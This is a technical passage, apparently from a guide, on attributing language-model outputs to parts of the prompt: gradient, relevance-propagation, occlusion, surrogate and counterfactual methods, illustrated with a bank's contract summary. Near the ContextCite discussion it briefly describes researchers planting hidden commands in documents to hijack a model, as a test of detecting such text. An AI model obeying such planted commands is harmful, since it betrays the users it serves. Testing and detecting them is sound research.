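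Nguyen cites two attempts to correct the path, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, which use different paths between the reference and the real input. The scores change with the path, so it is another choice to record. The bank's checklist already rules out credit for the opening marker, but other early tokens can also act as attention sinks. The analyst should therefore be suspicious of any map whose credit fades steadily from the first token.

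A further problem affects plain gradients and gradient times input even when the map looks clean. Deleting the late-payment clause is a large change, and a gradient measures only tiny ones. Pramanik and colleagues work out the error in using a gradient to predict the effect of masking tokens. If Δ is the total change in the embeddings, the error is

½ |Δᵀ *H* Δ|

where *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, at some point between the masked and the real input. The Hessian measures how much the gradient itself changes from place to place. If it stays about the same, doubling the size of the change makes the error four times as large.

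### Models that switch between experts

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, like the one in Nguyen's tests. In each layer, a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process a token. As the embeddings grow from zero to their full size, the router may switch a token from one expert to another, which makes the score jump.

Integrated Gradients can't account for a jump in a function's output. For example, a function that is 0 up to *x* = 1 and 1 after that has a gradient of 0 on both sides of the jump. The method therefore returns 0 however many steps it uses, even though the output changes by 1.

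Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 factual questions. When the routing could change at every step, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200, although it should shrink as the number of steps increases. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that each token kept the experts it had used for the real prompt. The median residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The residual was lower with frozen routing than with free routing on all 60 questions at 50 steps, and on 57 of them at 200.

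The same code produced attributions that satisfied completeness almost perfectly on a simple linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen1.5-MoE, also produced large, erratic residuals with free routing.

With the routing frozen, the attribution explains the score *given the experts that the model used* and leaves out any effect that the late-payment clause had on the choice of experts. For most purposes this omission seems acceptable, as long as the bank records the routing under "held fixed" in the checklist.

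A ranking can still be useful when the residual is large. Nguyen tested whether the top-scoring tokens mattered more than randomly chosen ones, first by deleting tokens in order of their score and then by adding them back in that order. The attributions beat random rankings on 91% of the explained tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well a ranking performed (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random ranking is a weak test, but an analyst who discarded every attribution with a residual of 50% would lose many useful rankings.

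The residual therefore limits what the bank can safely say about how much each part of the input contributed to the score. A residual of 47% is too large for the bank to claim that the late-payment clause accounts for 60% of the score, but it may still be safe to say that the clause ranks first if a deletion test supports this.

### Adding curvature and changing the score

HETA, the method by Pramanik and colleagues, tries to catch influence that the gradient misses. Its score for each token is

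*M* × (β*S* + γ*I*)

*S* measures curvature using the token's part of the Hessian. *I* measures how much masking the token changes the next-token probabilities. *M* is the token's share of the attention that flows through the layers to the prediction position. If no attention reaches that position from a token, the token's score is zero. The paper sets both β and γ to 0.5.

All three quantities are zero or positive, so HETA, like a norm, can't give negative scores. It could show that clause 9 matters, but not that the clause counts against the fee.

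HETA scored 9.9 on Llama-3.1 70B, against 1.55 for the next best method, in a test that disturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how much the output changes. The texts in this comparison had distracting sentences between related words. HETA also scored best on the other datasets and models.

I'm cautious about how much of this comes from curvature. A method scores well on the test if it finds tokens whose disturbance changes the output, and the *I* term measures almost exactly that by masking each token. Pramanik and colleagues do report that removing any one of the three parts makes the results worse. But curvature wouldn't help in their example of a flat region, a function that is zero on one side of a line, because the second derivative is zero there too.

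The paper also reports a second score, measured on inputs that place an irrelevant story next to the passage that answers a question. The score is the share of the attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, the score can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. Those figures are best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy.

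Pramanik and colleagues also acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than other methods and becomes less efficient on long texts. Their standard version approximates the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens, so a 40-page contract would need many windows. For the 70B model, they computed curvature in only the last six layers.

Liu and colleagues take a cheaper route. They keep the plain gradient and its norm, but change the score. The model's last layer produces a list of numbers, *y*, from which it computes all the logits. Their method, Jacobian Scopes, picks a direction *v* in the space of such lists and explains how far *y* extends in that direction. One backward pass is enough for any choice of *v*, and they propose three:

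- **Semantic Scope** uses the output weights for one token, so the score is simply that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole set of next-token probabilities the most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of *y* itself, so the score measures how sharply the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

Fisher Scope suits cases where many next words are acceptable. When Llama-3.2 3B translated a difficult phrase from Dante's *Inferno*, its probabilities were spread over several wordings, so choosing one to explain would have been arbitrary. Fisher Scope showed which Italian words influenced the distribution as a whole.

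To test the methods, Liu and colleagues replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets and six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins were often small. On one dataset, Llama-3.2 1B scored −1.32 with Fisher Scope, −1.28 with gradient times input and −0.26 with random tokens (more negative is better).

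Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though they had no information about which word was correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole set of probabilities are usually also the ones that the likely answers depend on. This is useful when the right answer is unknown. But the bank already knows that it wants to explain "an" rather than "no", and a score that ignores both words can't distinguish a clause that favours the fee from one that only makes the model more certain. The framework allows *v* to be any direction, so the bank can use the output weights for "an" minus those for "no", which gives the contrastive score from its checklist.

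### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the score instead of computing how the score would change. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's central principle as conservation, which means that the contributions in every layer should add up to the logit being explained.

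Suppose a unit in the network adds an input of 6 to an input of 4 and gets 10. If the unit has already received a relevance of 5 from the layer above, it passes 3 to the first input and 2 to the second, in proportion to what they contributed. Written as a rule, where *wⱼᵢ* is the weight from input *i* to unit *j* and *zⱼ* is the unit's total:

*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*wⱼᵢxᵢ* / (*zⱼ* + ε)) × *Rⱼ*

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Repeating this down to the embeddings gives each token its share.

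This works well for sums, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also use other operations. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for these. When a layer multiplies an attention weight by the information it lets through, each gets half the relevance. A normalisation layer, which rescales a list of numbers, passes relevance straight through, because a simple linear approximation would lose about 99% of it. The softmax inside the attention mechanism gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. AttnLRP lets that part absorb some of the relevance, so the token scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

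In practice, the calculation resembles gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass, with different rules at certain layers.

The modifications greatly improved results in the original tests. When Llama 2-7B (2023) predicted next words in Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.9, against 4.1 for Integrated Gradients and 0.2 for gradient times input. The score compares the effect of removing the least relevant tokens first with that of removing the most relevant first. On Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model also from 2023, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was part of the correct answer for 96% of questions, compared with 68% for Integrated Gradients. The Mixtral result measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since using it to judge faithfulness would mean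 assuming that the model used the same words a person would.

Newer work has extended the approach. The method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) follows the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so it isn't tied to one kind of model. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions did not attribute relevance to token positions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) criticizes the approach over disagreement between its relevance scores and the effect of removing one part of the input at a time.

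Jantsch and colleagues start from the output weights for the target token, propagate them backwards through the layers, and take the dot product with each embedding. Their treatment of the softmax comes from AttnLRP. At each layer, they give half the weight to the paths that carry information and half to the attention and gating that control where it goes.

On Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 28.1 on factual sentences, 74.8 on questions about a paragraph and 30.2 on film reviews, well ahead of Integrated Gradients each time. The lead was largest on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. They report the same pattern on other models, including Qwen3-4B. But the comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, the method most similar to theirs, so it doesn't show whether theirs is better.

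It also falls well short of completeness. On 200 factual sentences, the sum of the scores differed from the target logit by an average of 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. So the bank could use these scores to rank clauses, but not to state what percentage of the logit came from each.

### What it costs, and what the bank can say

Gradient methods need memory for each layer's results as well as for the weights. A program can save memory by recomputing some of these results when it needs them. With this recomputation, relevance propagation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the length of the text, according to Achtibat and colleagues. Their open-source library, LXT, includes an example for Llama models. Plain gradients are also quick to compute. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on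 a single graphics card, less than half as long as the forward pass.

Suppose the contract has 20,000 tokens in 60 clauses. A plain gradient scores every token with one forward and one backward pass. Integrated Gradients with 200 steps needs 200 of each. Deleting each token in turn would take 20,000 forward passes, but deleting each clause in turn would take only 60. If the bank only wants to compare clauses, Integrated Gradients may therefore take more compute than deleting them. Gradients are most useful when the analyst wants to find the individual words or phrases in a long text that affect the output.

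If the bank uses a plain gradient map and averages the norms over each clause, it could report a result like this: "With the words 'There is' held fixed, the model's preference for 'an' over 'no' was more sensitive, on average, to small changes in the late-payment clause's tokens than to equally small changes in any other clause's tokens." For Integrated Gradients, the bank should instead name the reference input and report the clause's share of the difference in score, the residual and the number of steps.

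Neither statement shows that the clause caused the fee, or that the fee would disappear without it. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), whose theorem Nguyen discusses, proved that methods that satisfy completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a misleading feature. Integrated Gradients is one of these methods.

Low attributions need at least as much care as high ones. A clause's attribution can be close to zero because the model did not use the clause, or because the model's output score had levelled off, as in the example where *x* = 2. Before the bank rules out a clause with a low attribution that a lawyer would expect to matter, such as clause 9, it should delete the clause and compute the output score again.

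## Occlusion and the removal of context

The simplest form of occlusion is to delete a clause from the prompt and recompute the output score. The analyst needs only the log-probability of a chosen response, not the model's weights.

### Leaving out one part at a time

The basic procedure is called leave-one-out:

1. Run the model on the whole prompt and keep its response.
2. Compute the log-probability of the words to explain, holding any earlier words of the response fixed.
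3. Delete one part of the prompt, such as a sentence.
4. Compute the log-probability of the same words again, without letting the model write a new response.
5. Subtract the second log-probability from the first. The difference is the part's score.
6. Put the part back and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next one.

As a formula:

scoreᵢ = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x* without part *i*)

Suppose the contract had only four sentences and the bank wanted to explain the words "23 euros". With invented numbers:

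| Sentence deleted | Probability of "23 euros" | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | −1.02 | |
| "The bank takes all charges from the current account." | 0.34 | −1.08 | 0.06 |
| "Each late payment costs 23 euros." | 0.045 | −3.10 | 2.08 |
| "The customer may repay early at no cost." | 0.36 | −1.02 | 0 |
| "Changing the payment date costs 40 euros." | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.22 |

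The last sentence has a negative score because it contains a competing figure, 40 euros. Without that figure, "23 euros" becomes a quarter more likely.

The sentence about early repayment scores zero only because the question is about the amount. The bank's checklist also includes the question of why the model wrote "an" rather than "no". Suppose that deleting the sentence raises the probability of "an" from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowers that of "no" from 0.30 to 0.15. The difference between their log-probabilities rises from 0.69 to 1.61, so the sentence scores −0.92 on this question. The negative score means that the sentence shifted the model towards "no" fee, but not enough to make "no" more probable than "an".

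Leave-one-out scores don't have the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. The four scores in the table add up to 1.92, but deleting all four sentences at once could lower the log-probability by much more than that, or by less. The bank therefore shouldn't convert the scores into percentages of the answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use "context attribution" to mean scoring the sentences or documents supplied with a question. Contributive attribution looks for text that caused the model to write something, while corroborative attribution looks for text that supports what it wrote, as a citation should. The bank needs contributive attribution to explain the invented early repayment fee. No sentence in the contract supports the fee, so a search for support finds nothing, but leave-one-out identifies the late-payment sentence that the model misread.

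### Deleting, masking and replacing

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the analyst deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead. Contracts contain many such links. A clause that refers to "the charge in clause 7" makes little sense without clause 7, so a drop in probability after clause 7 is removed could come from the broken reference rather than the missing charge.

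Masking replaces text with a placeholder, which keeps the numbering and makes the gap visible. But the placeholder is also an input, and seeing "[removed]" in a contract may lower a model's confidence in all its answers.

A third option is to replace the text with something plausible. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) picks 30% of the tokens at random and replaces them with predictions from RoBERTa, an older model trained to guess missing words. If the probability of the original next token falls, the method raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of all the others. It repeats this with new random selections until it can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and still find the original next token among the top three guesses of the model being explained. Finally, it converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so it can't show that a token counted against the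 answer.

Zhao and Shan report that ReAGent was more faithful than seven other methods, including Integrated Gradients, on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. All six models are now outdated. Two other ways of choosing the replacement tokens worked poorly, so the quality of the replacements seems to matter.

Replacement also changes what the drop in probability measures. If RoBERTa turns "23" into "25", the contract still has a late-payment charge, so the drop measures the effect of the exact figure but not the effect of having a charge.

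Deleting whole clauses is a sensible default for the bank. The bank should then replace the highest-scoring clause with text such as "This clause is not in use" and score it again. If the clause scores highly only when it is deleted, the deletion probably broke a reference.

### Rescoring the old answer or generating a new one

Step 4 of the procedure rescores the original answer. Another option is to have the model write a new answer to the shortened prompt and compare it with the original, which works with APIs that return only text. MExGen, the method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that starts with large parts and divides the important ones, supports both approaches.

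When log-probabilities are available, MExGen averages them over the tokens of the original response. Otherwise, it scores the similarity between the original and new responses. It can compare their embeddings, use BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, or use another model to judge whether one text implies the other. In the paper's tests on summaries of news articles, BERTScore gave rankings closest to those from log-probabilities. The log-probability rankings also performed best under other measures, and the paper recommends using log-probabilities when available.

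General similarity measures are a poor fit for the bank's complaint, because two 200-word summaries that differ only in whether they say there is an early repayment fee would score as almost identical. It would be better to generate a batch of summaries for each deletion and count how many mention the fee.

Rescoring has a weakness too, because it can miss a new error. Without the late-payment clause, the probability of "23 euros" falls to 0.045, but the model might now write "40 euros", another invented fee that the bank would find only by generating a new summary. If the bank has log-probabilities, it can use them to rank the clauses, then delete the top clause and generate a few dozen summaries to see what the model writes in place of the error.

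### When the same fact appears twice

Leave-one-out can miss a cause completely if the prompt contains it twice. Suppose the 23-euro charge appears both in the late-payment clause and in a table of charges at the back of the contract, and either is enough to produce the error. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two passages, with 1 for present and 0 for deleted:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

Suppose a prompt contains two passages, either of which is enough to give the model's answer a score of 1. Deleting just one passage leaves the score at 1, so each passage gets a leave-one-out score of 0. Deleting both lowers the answer's score to 0. An analyst who looked only at the leave-one-out scores would conclude that neither passage mattered.

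Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team, avoid this. Start from an empty prompt, add the parts one by one in some order, and note how much the score changes when part *i* arrives. The Shapley value of part *i* is the average of this change over all possible orders. Written as a sum over every set *S* of the other parts, where *n* is the number of parts and |*S*| the size of the set:

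φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Two passages can be added in only two orders. In each order, the passage added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.5. The values always add up to the full prompt's score minus the empty prompt's score.

Shapley values have their own blind spot, though, which shows up when the model needs both passages. One clause might set the charge and another define when it applies, so that the score is *x*₁ × *x*₂:

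| Method | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keeping only that passage | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients assign credit both when either passage alone is enough to produce the output and when both are needed, but they can't distinguish the two cases. Leave-one-out can if the analyst also runs the opposite test, which keeps one passage and deletes the rest. To fix the output, the bank would have to reword both passages if either is enough, but only one if both are needed.

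Real documents often produce the first pattern. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity along with six relevant passages. For Qwen 3 32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first produced 57% of the accuracy gain from all six when it was the only one in the prompt. Removing it from the full set reduced the gain by only 7%, because the other five could usually replace it.

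In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on GPT-2 with a standard set of reading questions, adding repeated instructions, paraphrases and overlapping passages to the prompts. They counted only cases where the added text left the answer unchanged. They then measured how much duplicates split the credit for an answer, where lower is better. Removing parts of the prompt scored 0.73, their own method, RISE, scored 0.50, and attention weights scored 0.29.

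RISE scores each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output once the rest is known. The paper presents this as a solution to duplication, using the example of a pedestrian who gets the same directions from two people: the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But the paper also proves that two exact copies both get zero under RISE, the same problem that leave-one-out has. The results are also hard to interpret. Attention weights, which the paper criticises, did best in the main comparison, and RISE scores 0.50 on one measure in the main text but 0.06 to 0.10 on the same measure in an appendix.

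In a more useful example from the same paper, removing parts of the input put 92% of the credit on the question and 8% on a single passage. This split is accurate, because a model can't answer a question it never received, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which passage led to the answer. The bank should therefore leave "Summarise this contract" out of the ranking and score only its other instructions and the clauses.

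Finding duplicates by removing each pair of clauses in turn from a 60-clause contract takes 1,770 runs. It is usually quicker to search the prompt for every mention of 23 euros and delete them together.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Computing exact Shapley values for 60 clauses would require more than a billion billion different prompts. ContextCite is a cheaper way to learn from deleting several parts at once. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates how the language model responds to deletions, and uses the surrogate's weights as the scores. The steps are:

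1. Make a random version of the context by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original response for that version.
3. Convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line, but the converted number has no such limits.
4. Repeat with new random versions.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted number from the list of sentences that were present.

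Write *v* for that list, with a 1 for each sentence present and a 0 for each one deleted, and *g*(*v*) for the converted number. The fit chooses a constant *b* and one weight *w*ᵢ per sentence to minimise

Σ (*g*(*v*) − *b* − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|

where the outer sum runs over the random versions. The second term is a penalty, known as the lasso, that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Because of the conversion in step 3, the scores aren't on the same scale as those from leave-one-out. In the four-sentence example, the drop from 0.36 to 0.045 is worth 2.48 here rather than 2.08.

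The penalty reduces the number of measurements the method needs. Fitting 98 weights normally takes at least 98 measurements. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and when most weights are zero, the number of measurements needed grows very slowly with the length of the context. In their main example, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The same 32 runs can explain any statement in the response, so the bank could investigate both the fee and the interest rate without more runs.

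To measure accuracy, they made new random deletions, predicted the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and compared the order of the predictions with the order of the actual probabilities. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order was the same. Trinh and colleagues repeated this test on LLaMA 3 8B and the newer Qwen 3 32B:

| Task | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
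| Questions about a Wikipedia article | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Questions that combine several documents | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| News summaries | 0.94 | 0.85 |

These figures are high, but as Trinh and colleagues point out, the test measures exactly what ContextCite fits, so it favours ContextCite over competing methods.

Planted instructions are a more independent test, because the researchers know the cause in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid commands in documents to hijack the response. One type of attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B in 91 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. On a smaller model, it ranked the planted text first 90% of the time in a set of only 20 documents with commands written by hand. However, such commands strongly affect the output, and a misread clause may be harder to find.

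In another case, a model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, even after the researchers removed the attack they had planted in it. ContextCite traced the refusal to one sentence that nobody had planted, about a war protester who had set himself on fire.

When a fact appears twice in the context, ContextCite handles it better than leave-one-out does. If either passage is enough on its own, random deletion removes both in a quarter of the versions, and a linear fit without the penalty gives each passage a weight of 0.5. The fit is poor, with an error of 0.25 in all four combinations, because a linear model can't represent "either is enough". The weights also shrink quickly with more copies, to about 0.06 each with five, and the penalty may reduce even that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention this risk and suggest holding out a few random deletions to check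 the surrogate's predictions.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) take the idea of a surrogate further for models that return only text. They collect many prompts and responses from a model and train a network to tell which pairs belong together. They then train a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen output sentence. Once both networks are trained, explaining an output requires no further calls to the language model and no deletions from the prompt. The paper describes the method as observational rather than causal. It could suggest clauses for the bank to test, but the bank would have to delete them to get evidence of their effect.

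### Long documents

Leave-one-out needs one run for the full prompt and one for each part. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts that bring this cost down:

- **Reusing earlier work.** In a left-to-right model, nothing that comes later in the text affects the calculations for earlier tokens. When the analyst deletes clause 40, the stored results for clauses 1 to 39 are still valid. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice.
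- **Starting with large parts.** The method scores whole paragraphs, discards all but the highest-scoring ones, and then scores the sentences in what is left. In a test with Llama 3.1 70B, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's response. Its scores correlated with those of the 70B model at 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.
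- **Checking the finalists.** The small model selects the most promising sentences and the large model rescores only those. When the 8B model kept just ten sentences, they included 85% of the ones that stood out for the 70B model.

Together, these can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Suppose the contract has 60 clauses of five sentences each. Scoring every sentence takes 300 deletions. Scoring the clauses first, then only the sentences in the top six, takes 60 deletions from the full contract and 30 from a text a tenth as long, which is about a fifth of the computation.

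The shortcuts also have drawbacks. If a fact appears in two clauses, both can score near zero in the first round, and the method then discards both. The small model must also closely resemble the large one. The correlations come from models of the same family on one set of questions, and a bank that rents a closed model may have no small model from the same family to use.

MExGen also moves from large parts to small ones, but it leaves the low-scoring parts in the prompt. It uses grammar to divide the text into sentences, phrases and words, scores the sentences, and splits the top few into phrases. It then scores the resulting mix of phrases and whole sentences. The late-payment clause might be split into "for each late payment" and "a charge of 23 euros" while the other 59 clauses stay whole. Monteiro Paes and colleagues released the code in ICX360, IBM's open-source toolkit.

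Within this procedure, the analyst can score parts in three ways, the first of which is leave-one-out. The second, C-LIME, fits a linear surrogate, as ContextCite does, but deletes only a few parts at a time so that the shortened prompts stay close to the original. It uses perhaps ten deletions per part. The third, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values by deleting only combinations of neighbouring parts. This keeps the computation proportional to the length of the text, but it would not help with the table of charges at the back of the contract, because L-SHAP never deletes two distant passages at the same time.

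Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out by removing the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the output score fell. For a small summarisation model on short news summaries, C-LIME and L-SHAP both scored 14.7 and leave-one-out 14.1. On the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, C-LIME scored 21.3, L-SHAP 21.2 and leave-one-out 18.4. The models are all old now, but the results suggest that plain leave-one-out is a reasonable place to start.

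None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee, but in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that an algorithm can estimate the leave-one-out values of all the tokens in a prompt with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

Their method treats deletion as a dial instead of a switch. Each token *i* has a setting *w*ᵢ from 0, which leaves it fully active, to 1, which makes the model's attention ignore it. The output score is then a function of all the settings, and near the original prompt the algorithm can write it as a Taylor series:

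*f*(*w*) = *f*(0) + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ + terms of second order, third order and so on

One backward pass gives the first-order terms for every token, which is the information in a plain gradient. There are too many higher-order terms to compute one by one, so the algorithm estimates them. It perturbs all the tokens at once in a random direction, which gives a rough estimate for every token, and combines many such estimates. For the few tokens whose estimates remain unreliable, it computes the leave-one-out value exactly.

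The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. If it holds, the number of calls needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 times a constant, whether the prompt has 2,000 tokens or 200,000. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm of this general type can do better by more than a constant factor.

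The bank can't use this with a rented model, because the algorithm needs gradients. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary run, since it computes several orders of derivatives. In experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a simple retrieval task, the terms shrank in a way that fits the assumption. It is an open question whether larger models behave the same way. Mixture-of-experts models look like a difficult case, because their scores can jump when the router changes experts. Even a perfect estimate of a leave-one-out value would be zero for a fact that appears twice.

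### Facts the model already knows

Suppose the bank's summary also states that the customer can withdraw from the loan within 14 days. Clause 12 of the contract grants this right. But 14 days is also the standard period in EU consumer credit law, and it probably appeared many times in the model's training data. When the analyst deletes clause 12, the model may still write "14 days" with almost the same probability. The clause would then get a score near zero even though it supports the statement.

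This is in effect the same problem as a fact that appears twice, except that one copy is in the model's weights, where the analyst can't delete it. Trinh and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding knowledge to a model's weights themselves. They built 1,987 examples from the cybersecurity questions. Each question came with six passages, three from each of two document collections. They ranked the passages with four methods, fine-tuned the model on only one of the collections, and ranked the passages again.

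The four methods were ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM, which searches long contexts using scores like those of leave-one-out, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a comparison of the model's internal states. The researchers measured how well the rankings from before and after training agreed, giving most weight to the top places. A score of 1 means full agreement. On LLaMA 3 8B:

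| Method | Agreement before and after training |
|---|---|
| TokenShapley | 0.43 |
| ContextCite | 0.42 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 |

Across the three models in the study, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on this measure, so for some methods the ranking before training barely predicted the ranking afterwards.

For the three methods that use the probability of the response, scores also fell after training. Trinh and colleagues then adapted all four methods to label each passage as already known or new to the model. The best result on LLaMA 3 8B was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

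The paper concludes that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank whether or not the model also knows the fact. This conclusion is too strong if the scores are meant to measure what caused the output. Once a model has learned a fact, the passage affects the output less, so its contributive score should fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say this follows from their definition but may surprise users. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways unrelated to the new facts, and a comparison with a model trained on unrelated documents would show how much of the change in ranking came from that.

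The practical danger is the same on either view. NIST uses the word "confabulation" for false content that a model states confidently, and it is tempting to look for it by checking whether a statement has a high-scoring source. This check would flag the 14-day period, which is correct and in the contract. It would pass the early repayment fee, because the late-payment clause has a high score. The bank has to ask separately whether a passage supports the statement, which someone can judge by reading it, and whether the passage affected the output:

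| | The passage supports the statement | The passage doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | The model probably used it, and the statement agrees with it | The model may have misread it, as with the 23-euro fee |
| **Low score** | The model may know the fact from training, or the prompt may contain it elsewhere, as with the 14 days | The passage probably isn't the source |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a version of this combined check. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences for an answer it had produced and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better this way than when it reread the whole context, but by at most about 5%.

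A low score doesn't show that a passage was irrelevant. The bank can delete the passage together with every other mention of the same fact, then delete the whole contract and ask the question again. If "14 days" is still as likely with no contract in the prompt, the model can produce it from training or from the bank's instructions. The bank would then have to compare the statement with clause 12 directly, because the period in the next contract might be 30 days and the model might still write 14.

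## Counterfactual prompts

The bank can use counterfactual prompts, which change one part of a prompt and leave the rest alone, for two tasks. It can search for the smallest deletion from the contract that stops the assistant from stating an early repayment fee, though a search tries so many edits that some will seem to work by luck. It can also pick one attribute in advance, such as the customer's gender, and test whether changing it changes the summary. If the summary does change, the bank may wrongly attribute to gender an effect that any small rewording would have had.

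### Searching for the smallest part responsible

Counterfactual explanations come from work on systems that make simple decisions. A rejected applicant might learn, in an example that Goethals and colleagues repeat, that a loan request $16,000 lower would have succeeded. They list four obstacles to explaining a language model this way, and deal with each in turn:

1. A loan system returns a decision, but a language model returns a text. They add a classifier that reads each output and reports whether it has some feature, such as negative sentiment. The model and the classifier together then act like a system with a single decision.
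2. Most older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, whereas the meaning of a text depends on order and grammar. They leave the prompt in order and work on words if it is short or sentences if it is long.
3. The result depends on what replaces the missing part, and on which combinations the search tries. They mask each part with underscores and leave other replacements open to the user.
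4. The same prompt gives different outputs. They run each version many times, combine the classifier's results into a score, such as an average or a percentage, and set a threshold for it.

A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of prompt parts that, when masked together, move the score across the threshold. The set must be minimal, so masking only some of its parts would not be enough.

The first illustration uses GPT-2 and the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Across 100 runs, the average sentiment was negative, although some of the stories were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment of 100 new stories was positive. So the explanation is that the average sentiment would have been positive without "horrible". Many of the new stories were still negative, and someone who wanted almost no very negative stories would get a different explanation,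 or none.

The bank also has to choose a threshold. Suppose the assistant states an early repayment fee in 60 of 100 summaries, and masking the late-payment clause lowers this to 20. The clause is an explanation if the threshold is 30 in 100, but not if the bank will accept no more than 1 in 100, in which case the search has to move on to pairs of clauses.

The bank's classifier could be another language model, or a simple rule that flags any sentence about early repayment that contains a sum of money. Its errors also affect the score. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct summaries, the score will stay near 2 in 100 even after the bank has removed every cause of the fee.

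The search itself has two phases. Steps 1 and 2 score the parts, and steps 3 to 5 build the explanations:

1. Run the original prompt many times and compute its score. Stop if the score doesn't exceed the threshold.
2. Mask one part, run the masked prompt the same number of times and compute the score again. Do this for every part.
3. Record each part whose masking is enough by itself.
4. Combine the remaining parts into pairs, then into larger groups, and test these. Groups whose members scored lowest in step 2 go first.
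5. When a group works, record it and skip every larger group that contains it. Stop after a set number of explanations or when the time runs out.

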